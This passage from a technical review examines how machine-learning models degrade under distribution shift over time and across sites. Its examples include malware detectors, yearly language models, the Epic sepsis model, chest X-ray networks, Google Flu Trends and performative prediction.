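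The standard random split of data into training and test sets hides change over time. Suppose a new family of malicious apps appears in March, in 100 slightly different versions. If the test set is a random 10% of the data, about 90 of these versions end up in the training set and 10 in the test set, so a detector only has to recognize near-copies of apps it was trained on. If the training data end in February, the detector sees none of the versions in advance, like a real detector in use when the family appeared. A random split correctly estimates accuracy on more apps from the same period, but a developer usually needs to know the accuracy on apps that don't exist yet.

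### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran the backtests behind a widely quoted claim that 91% of models get worse with age. They tested four standard methods (a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, next-day prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They simulated many deployments for each of the 128 pairings of method and dataset. In each simulation, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, then divided its mean squared error at some later date by its error at the time of training. They reported "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the pairings.

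The paper gives no minimum rise in error, length of time or statistical test for what counted as degradation in the 91%, so a slight upward trend may have counted. In a separate chart for two of the datasets, a model counts as accurate while its squared error stays below twice the initial value, but the paper doesn't connect this limit to the 91%. Doubling the squared error would also lower R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains) more for some models than for others, because they all began with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9. If the outcomes vary as much as before, an R² of 0.9 would fall to 0.8, and an R² of 0.7 would fall to 0.4.

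The 128 results are also far from independent. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and one winter storm or market fall can affect many of them at once. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many models degrade in general.

The individual results are more informative. On one dataset, the linear model stayed accurate throughout, while the neural network began to fail after a year. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, and a weather model trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year. Vela and his co-authors chose datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome, and they concluded that drift in the data cannot fully explain how models age. This goes too far, because a fixed model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outputs changes. Their results do show that a harmful change may not show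 up in a plot of the outcomes, and that it affects some methods much more than others.

### Malware detectors

Android malware detectors scored much lower than their published results when they were trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which is close to most estimates for Android apps. They first scored two well-known detectors with ten-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits the apps into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Then they trained the same detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps and two more years of data.

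The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision P with recall R (the share of malware that the detector catches) as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Later test years | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid (random forest) | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin (linear) | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

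Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data, since cross-validation trains on 90% of all the apps and the split by date trains only on apps from 2014. But the gap is very large, and the neural network held up no better than the linear detector that used the same features.

Unrealistic test sets can hide the whole problem. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware to 90% in both training and testing, the F1 scores on later apps were 0.94 and 0.96. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, but only 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malware.

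A difference in dates between classes can also create a spurious feature. Some earlier studies took their malicious apps from older collections than their harmless ones. A detector can then separate the two by checking whether an app uses recently introduced Android functions, which indicates its age but not whether it is dangerous.

Attackers cause some of the change, because they gain by altering whatever a detector looks for, but harmless apps and Android itself also change. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows malware and malicious PDFs, whose makers also want to escape detection, so the size of the Android drop must depend on more than the presence of an adversary.

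The problem has persisted in newer data. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and tested six kinds of detector. Using features read from the app's files, the detectors had average F1 scores of about 0.9 on apps from the training period, about 0.4 on somewhat later apps, and 0.28 to 0.36 on much later ones. Scores varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for the middle group.

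The detectors' AUROC (the probability that a detector scores a random malicious app above a random harmless one) fell much less than their F1 score. For XGBoost, a standard method, F1 went from 0.92 to 0.39 to 0.32 over the three periods, while AUROC went from 0.98 to 0.85 and stayed there. The old detector could still rank later apps fairly well, so some of its low F1 score may come from a cutoff that no longer suits the data or from a change in the share of malware. Either problem is easier to fix than a detector that can no longer tell malicious apps from harmless ones.

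Systems built on language models can show less of this decline, possibly because their training data covers the test period. In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021, while a group of language-model agents with no training on the task stayed between about 87% and 92%. The underlying language model may have learned from text written after 2021, including descriptions of the malware in the test. If so, the comparison is a backtest only for the detector.

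### One language model for each year

Thomas and colleagues directly tested how time affects language models. They took three large collections of web text spanning 2013 to 2025 and trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection. Every model had the same design and was trained on the same amount of text, about 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then scored every model on text from every year.

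Some years' text is harder to predict than others', whatever the model. To remove this effect, Thomas and colleagues calculated an excess loss,

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s. The second term is the loss of a model trained on the test year itself, so the difference measures only the cost of training on the wrong year.

Excess loss was lowest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly with the gap between them. It grew faster when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer. A likely reason is that text from 2020 still covers the events of 2015, so training on it also prepares a model for older text. The malware results have the same asymmetry. Pendlebury and colleagues measured an F1 score for Drebin of 0.76 on past malware and 0.58 on future apps. Backtests that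 ignore the direction of time therefore tend to be too optimistic.

Some of the drift came from changes in how the text was collected, not in how people write. In 2017, Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. This hardly matters to a model's developer, because a change in collection shifts the training distribution too. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiment establishes the pattern but not how much performance a leading model loses per year.

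For existing models, Thomas and colleagues could only track scores on dated questions, and the scores did not always fall on later questions. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were less accurate on later questions in SCIDOCA, a test of matching citations in scientific papers to the works they cite. The same models did better on later stories in StreamingQA, which asks about news from 2007 to 2020. These trends combine the effects of distributional shift and changes in question difficulty. For example, SCIDOCA's answer options include the other papers cited in the same article, so its questions get harder if reference lists grow longer. Researchers can't separate the two effects without a version of GPT-5.6 trained on each year's data.

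A company choosing a model may only need to predict next year's accuracy. Benchmarks usually pool questions from many years into one score, which assumes that old questions are as informative as new ones. Thomas and colleagues compared this with using only the latest year's score, for 19 versions of open models on 12 datasets. Using only the latest score reduced the average forecast error from 3.1 percentage points to 2.0. For monthly forecasts, the error fell from 2.2 points to 1.7, and a dedicated forecasting model reduced it to 1.3, perhaps because a single month's score is noisy.

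Pooling can also lead to choosing the wrong model for years. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest pooled average in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them. Llama had done better on the earliest papers, and those scores continued to dominate the average. The latest monthly score gave better forecasts than the pooled average but was worse at picking the best model, because most of the forecast error it removed was common to all the models and so didn't affect their ranking.

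Training on recent data also helped, but not in every case. When Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to classify software vulnerabilities, training on examples from the latest year gave 2.6 points higher accuracy on the following year's data than training on the same number of examples from all earlier years. In pretraining, limiting the text to the last five years usually improved results on later web text and medical abstracts but made no clear difference on scientific papers.

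### New prompts and new users

Time also changes who uses a model and what they ask of it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a public collection of about a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the English requests in three ways: by date, by type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by location. They then fine-tuned three small models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 selections of requests and answers, which gave 81 models.

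In each of 192 settings, a model answered 100 requests from a later period, a different user group or a different place. A second model, fine-tuned from the same base model on requests from that same period, group or place, answered them too. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged which answer was better. The similarity score in the table is MAUVE, which is near 1 when two sets of text have the same distribution. It was 0.96 for random samples of WildChat.

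| What differed | Settings | Similarity of requests | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The models lost an average of 73% of comparisons across all settings. The paper's summary describes this as a "large performance drop" and gives a figure of 88% for user groups. These are head-to-head loss rates, not falls in accuracy. A model could lose every comparison because its answers were very slightly worse than its opponent's, without users noticing a difference. The 73% also depends on the mix of settings, since two thirds involved new groups or places and the results were fairly close when only time changed.

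The study's design probably understates the effect of time. For example, when Seegmiller and Preum tested a model on requests from month 5, they compared it with one trained on requests from all months up to and including month 5. The two models' training data could therefore have covered much the same period, and only a fraction of the comparison model's examples came from the test month. In the tests of user groups and locations, all of the comparison model's examples came from the same group or location as the test requests.

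The result for user groups is harder to explain. Requests from different groups were more alike than requests from different months, yet the models almost never won. One possible explanation is that frequent users often send the same template with small changes. An opponent trained on that group would then have near-copies of the test requests in its training data, though none of the test requests themselves. This would still be a real advantage in use, but it would support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the ability to follow instructions does not transfer between groups.

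All three base models were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and each fine-tuning set had only 5,000 or 10,000 examples. The study is most relevant to a company that adapts a small model to its current customers and then enters a new market. It is much less informative about a large general-purpose model whose training already covers many kinds of users.

### Before and after the training cutoff

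Developers of large language models often publish a training cutoff, the date when the training data end. If a model could answer questions about everything before that date and nothing after it, a backtest would show steady accuracy up to the cutoff and then a sudden drop.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between two versions of a clinical guideline. The options included both the current and the outdated recommendation. Accuracy declined roughly linearly as the current guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training text because other authors have had longer to cite them. A model may therefore perform poorly on a guideline published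 a year before the cutoff, even though its training data included that guideline.

However, GPT-5, released in 2025, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. When asked what the older guideline had said, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. The effect of search tools on accuracy for current recommendations ranged from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 6.

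Other tests do find lower accuracy after the cutoff, and many researchers take this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model saw the older questions in training. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that this decay can depend heavily on wording. They had a language model rewrite 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labelled by date, so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on original problems from after their cutoffs, but showed no clear decay on the rewritten versions.

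Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with mathematics and physics papers. On reasoning questions that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher after their cutoffs than before. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken word for word from the papers' abstracts, the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs. The simplest explanation is that the models partly remembered the wording of older texts and rewriting removed this advantage. For questions about news events, rewriting reduced GPT-4o-mini's decay only from 7.6 points to 5.0, as expected if the model also lacked the newer facts.

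Decay of this kind can therefore mean that the old score was too high, not that the model has become worse at new problems. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a lack of decay does not rule out contamination, because a model may have trained on a paper and still not recognize a rewritten question about it.

Sometimes the correct answer has changed since a model was trained. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested language models on German laws amended after the models' training cutoffs. For example, a tenant objecting to the termination of a lease had to send a signed letter until the end of 2024, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. This is concept shift, because the same facts now lead to a different correct answer. Rephrasing the question cannot help a model that knows only the old rule. The models' answers to such questions were much worse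 when they had to rely on memory, and improved substantially when the system retrieved the version of the law in force on the relevant date.

### What historical data leave out

Backtests can give a developer information that was not available at the time. For instance, antivirus programs take about a year to settle on whether an Android app is malicious, according to research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite. A backtest uses the settled labels, but a company that trained a detector on last month's apps would have to use provisional ones.

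A deeper limitation is that the people in the data were not responding to the model being tested. The people who wrote the malware in 2015 and 2016 could not react to a detector that researchers ran on their apps years later. Against a live detector, they could submit new versions until one got through. WildChat users wrote to OpenAI's models, and someone who got a poor answer from a smaller model might have rephrased the request, asked for something easier or left.

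Institutions also adjust to a model's predictions. If a clinic scheduled patients using predicted waiting times, the waiting times would change, and the old data would no longer describe the clinic. Staff might learn when to ignore the predictions, or come to trust them too much. These responses could make the model's errors more or less harmful, and a backtest cannot show which, because nobody in the historical data saw the model's predictions.

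## Records of deployed systems and of models moved to new sites

Records from places that use a model also show how people respond to it. Other records show how a model trained at one hospital performs at another, where the patients, machines and practices differ. Many of the best-documented cases are medical, because hospitals routinely record a model's inputs and what later happened to the patient.

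### An X-ray model that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested the networks on X-rays of new patients from both institutions and on 3,807 X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana. No doctor used the results, so the study tested moving a model to a new site rather than deploying one. The table shows each network's AUROC.

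| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test, far above its score on either source alone. This is possible because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1% of NIH's. AUROC compares every positive X-ray with every negative one, and in nearly three quarters of these pairs the positive came from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

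A separate network identified the hospital that produced more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It was helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves. Within Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network always identified which of the two an image came from.

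To find out whether the pneumonia networks relied on the link between hospital and disease, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. With 5% pneumonia in both halves, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The link therefore caused the higher pooled score. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

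The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 arose because the pooled test overstated the network's performance, not because the move to Indiana harmed it. The score of 0.815 was the best of the three Indiana scores and slightly above the same network's score at Mount Sinai alone. The sources also labelled their images differently. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the difference in prevalence came from how pneumonia was defined.

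### The Epic Sepsis Model and the definition of sepsis

The meaning of the label matters even more in the best-known case of a deployed medical model, Epic Systems' sepsis model. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic, which sells software for patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

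*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

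In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed the model's apparent failure on new patients to a disagreement over what sepsis is and when it starts. Epic had counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. On this account, P(y|x) changed because y was defined differently, and the patients need not have changed.

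Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. That may explain some of them, but it can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

Two studies help to separate the effect of the sepsis definition on a model's score from the effect of the hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at one health system. For the same patients, it scored 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied a single definition at four health systems, and Epic's original model scored from 0.65 to 0.84 across them.

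So changing the definition alone can move the score by 9 points, at least for version 2, and changing the site alone can move it by 19. The gap at Michigan was 13 to 20 points. Singh's explanation could plausibly account for much of that gap, but a real difference between Michigan's patients and those of Epic's three health systems could account for just as much. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

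A model's accuracy differs between sites partly because some patients are harder to assess. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 encounters. The original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be hard to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems. If so, some of the lost accuracy would remain even for a model trained on the right population, as with the students' handwriting.

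Version 2 lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Its results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems and beat the original's at every one. But Epic had also changed the type of model, and no site ran version 2 without tuning, so Wong and colleagues could not say how much the local data had contributed. Local checks were still necessary, because the alert cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's cutoff, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

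### A decade at one hospital

In *AI Gone Astray*, a collaboration between the health news site STAT and researchers at MIT, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied how the performance of sepsis models changes over time at a single hospital. They had no access to the commercial models, so they built replicas from the published lists of inputs. Epic's list had more than 40 items, including diagnoses, laboratory results and medication, while the list from Dascena, a smaller company, had only six vital signs and the patient's age. They trained the replicas on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 at a Boston hospital and tested them on patients up to 2019.

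| Model (AUROC) | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, Dascena's inputs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

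The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up barely better than chance. Its score fell sharply in the period that includes October 2015, when the hospital switched from the international diagnosis codes ICD-9 to their successor, ICD-10. The network had learned only the old codes. After the switch, the input that had recorded a patient's diabetes was blank, even though the patient still had the disease.

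When Yang and colleagues removed the codes and retrained, the network's total loss shrank from 20 points to less than 5. They concluded that the switch was a major cause of decline in the models with Epic's inputs. This holds for the neural network but not for logistic regression, which lost 8 points with or without the codes, so the same change in the data can harm one model much more than another.

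The codes added little on a random split of all the years, where the network scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them. A developer who relied on that test would have seen no reason to leave them out, but by 2017 including them lowered the score by 15 points.

Part of the remaining decline probably comes from the label. The study counts patients as having sepsis only if staff suspected an infection, as judged from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Over the decade, the hospital took far fewer cultures early in a patient's stay, with swabs falling by 57% and screens for the resistant bacterium MRSA by 86%. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours into the stay. Patients may not have been falling ill any later, because ordering a culture later also makes the recorded onset later. Clinicians told the team that the hospital had acquired or partnered with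 other hospitals, which may have changed both its patients and its routines.

This is a backtest of replicas, so it shows what could have happened to a model of this kind if nobody had maintained it. A hospital running such a model in 2015 might have translated the new codes into the old ones.

### Four unchanged systems after launch

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides unusually detailed records of four systems at one large healthcare organization, covering 18 to 24 months after launch. System A warned ward teams about patients likely to need intensive care within a day, and System B warned about sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time.

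| System | AUROC: before launch, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before launch, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The calibration slope shows whether differences in predicted risk match differences in real risk. An analyst converts each predicted probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits the line

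log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds.

The slope, b, is ideally 1. When it is below 1, the predictions are too spread out. For example, if System A gives one patient ten times the odds of another and the slope is 0.71, the real odds differ by a factor of only about five (10^0.71).

AUROC can't detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when every difference shrinks in the same proportion. But a ward that acts whenever the predicted risk passes 20% needs that risk to be accurate. In Systems A and B, the slope had clearly fallen within six months while AUROC was still close to its value before launch, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

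The order was different in System D. Its AUROC fell by 3 points in the first six months and 7 points in all, the most of any system, while its calibration slope fell the least. The claim that calibration deteriorates first therefore describes two or three of these systems and is not yet a general rule.

Kopanitsa then looked for measures that varied with the slope. The slope was lower in periods when more inputs were missing, with standardized coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems. The coefficients for changes in patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and in every system they were compatible with no relation. Late data was also associated with a lower slope in Systems A, B and D, though not clearly in C. Changes in how common the outcome was were modestly associated with the slope in A and B.

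In Systems A and B, recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes were increasingly missing from the inputs. The patients may therefore have changed little, while the model received less complete data about them.

A missing test result can also be informative, since doctors order fewer tests for people who look well. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, trained models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on those admitted at weekends, when the pattern of testing differs. Many developers discard information about which tests are missing, hoping that the model will then transfer better to new settings. In this experiment, models that ignored this information were less accurate and also transferred worse.

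Kopanitsa's evidence comes from one author and one organization, and outsiders cannot check the systems because they are anonymous. Four systems over at most 24 months yield fewer than 100 monthly observations. The associations may not be causal, because a new records system or an overstretched ward could produce both missing data and worse predictions. The study also excluded retrained or adjusted systems. If hospitals mostly repair the models that drift badly, the worst cases are missing from the sample.

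### When a correct warning looks wrong

There is a deeper problem with judging a deployed model by what happened to its patients. Staff act on its warnings, and if the treatment works, the predicted event doesn't occur. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A doctor sees the warning and gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. In the records, this success is a false alarm. (Theorists call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative.)

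Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would go into shock, as would 20 of the other 900. The model's precision is 40% and its sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of those 40 cases, the records will contain 20 cases among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest, so precision will appear to be 20% and sensitivity 50%. Both figures fall because treatment prevented 20 cases, even though the model predicts untreated risk as well as before.

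*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated models whose true accuracy stayed constant. When alerts raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the measured precision by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might mistake the effect of a useful model's alerts for a loss of accuracy and retire the model.

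This doesn't undermine the evidence from the X-ray networks or the Boston replicas, because nobody treated patients on their advice. Nor does it affect Dutta's figures, since clinicians never saw the model's scores. It could matter a good deal for Kopanitsa's systems. If staff help the patients with the highest predicted risk, the real difference between high and low risk shrinks, which lowers the calibration slope. The slope fell by 0.30 in both systems A and B, which produced alerts or escalation lists, and by 0.17 and 0.14 in systems C and D, which didn't interrupt anyone.

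Some details suggest otherwise. The share of System A's patients who went to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so large-scale prevention is unlikely unless more patients were at risk to begin with. Successful treatment also wouldn't obviously explain why the slope was lower when more inputs were missing. Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem but has no group of untreated patients to measure it with.

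The bias can also make a model look better than it is. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of a sepsis case that Wong and colleagues used. They thought a large effect was unlikely, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change when version 2 arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

One remedy is to hide the scores of some randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them. This becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the warnings. Ansari and colleagues propose instead to estimate how many events the treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, the alerts prevented 20 cases per 1,000 patients, all among the 100 flagged, so the corrected precision is (20 observed + 20 prevented)/100, or 40%. This method recovered the true figures in their simulations.

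The correction requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, which is hard to get from ordinary records because doctors tend to treat sicker patients. It also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient and influences staff only through alerts. Epic's model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so the method in its current form does not apply to it.

### Outside the hospital

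Google Flu Trends is the classic case of a public forecasting system that drifted. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate, from the volume of certain searches, how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. Its developers had compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that matched best. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, call the original version part flu detector and part winter detector. Some terms unrelated to flu could match the CDC figures because they also rose every winter. The system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring.

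Google revised the model, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Lazer and his co-authors suspected that changes to Google's search engine were the cause. It had begun to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. They couldn't test this properly because Google had not published the search terms. They did show that a simple projection from the CDC's slightly older figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

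On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars already treated dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

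The power cut caused covariate shift by suddenly making dark traffic signals far more common than usual. According to Waymo, the weak point was the human backup. The company had introduced these human checks when its fleet was small, and one worker can easily handle a rare request from a single car. A power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request in the same hour. Tests that score each intersection separately would not reveal this problem, because the delay depends on how many other cars are waiting for an answer.

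## Systems whose own outputs change the data

The Boston hospital would have switched diagnosis codes in 2015 regardless of which sepsis model it was running. Other shifts, like the one in imitation learning, happen only because a model is in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, calls a shift exogenous if its cause lies outside the model and endogenous if deploying the model causes it. Endogenous shift makes testing harder because each candidate model would produce different data, but developers only have data collected under the model they were already using.

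Liu, Chen and Wei (2021) showed in *Induced Domain Adaptation* that the 2010 bound on target error still holds in this setting. But the bound's distance term and λ now depend on the classifier, so two classifiers with the same source error can have different bounds. Estimating either bound before deployment requires some knowledge of how people will respond.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

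Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard mathematical treatment of such cases. In it, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. That model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ). Retraining a stable model on the data it produces gives back the same model.

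In the simplest case, the model is a single number θ that predicts everyone's outcome. Suppose that once people have seen the prediction, the mean outcome becomes 10 + 0.5θ. Retraining with squared error sets θ to the mean of the latest outcomes. If θ starts at 0, retraining moves it to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and it approaches 20. A prediction of 20 is stable because the mean outcome is then 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

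Retraining is guaranteed to converge if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters change, and β is an upper limit on how fast the loss's slope changes as the data or parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in this example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is ε, which is 0.5. The distance from the stable point, 20, halves each round, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5.

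The table shows what happens when people respond more strongly.

| Mean outcome after prediction θ | Data used for retraining | Predictions, starting from 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | Latest round | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| 10 + 1.5θ | Latest round | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows without limit |
| 10 − 1.5θ | Latest round | 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 | Swings ever more widely |
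| 10 − 1.5θ | All rounds, equally weighted | 10, 2.5, 3.75, 3.91 | Approaches 4 |

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it includes data from earlier deployments. The last row illustrates this result. Including the earlier data damps the swings in the third row, but it would not help in the second, where every round pushes the prediction in the same direction.

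Retraining can also be slow. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that drivers respond to a navigation system within hours, but a bank may wait years to observe defaults. If each round takes three years, the bank in the first row needs nine years to get from 0 to 17.5.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% plus 0.3 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 64.3% is stable, because it makes the chance 64.3% too. A forecast of 75% is too high, since it raises the chance only to 67.5%. Yet its expected squared error is lower (0.225 against 0.230), because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in an overview also called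 *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning. A company with many users can lower its error by changing what they do instead of predicting it better.

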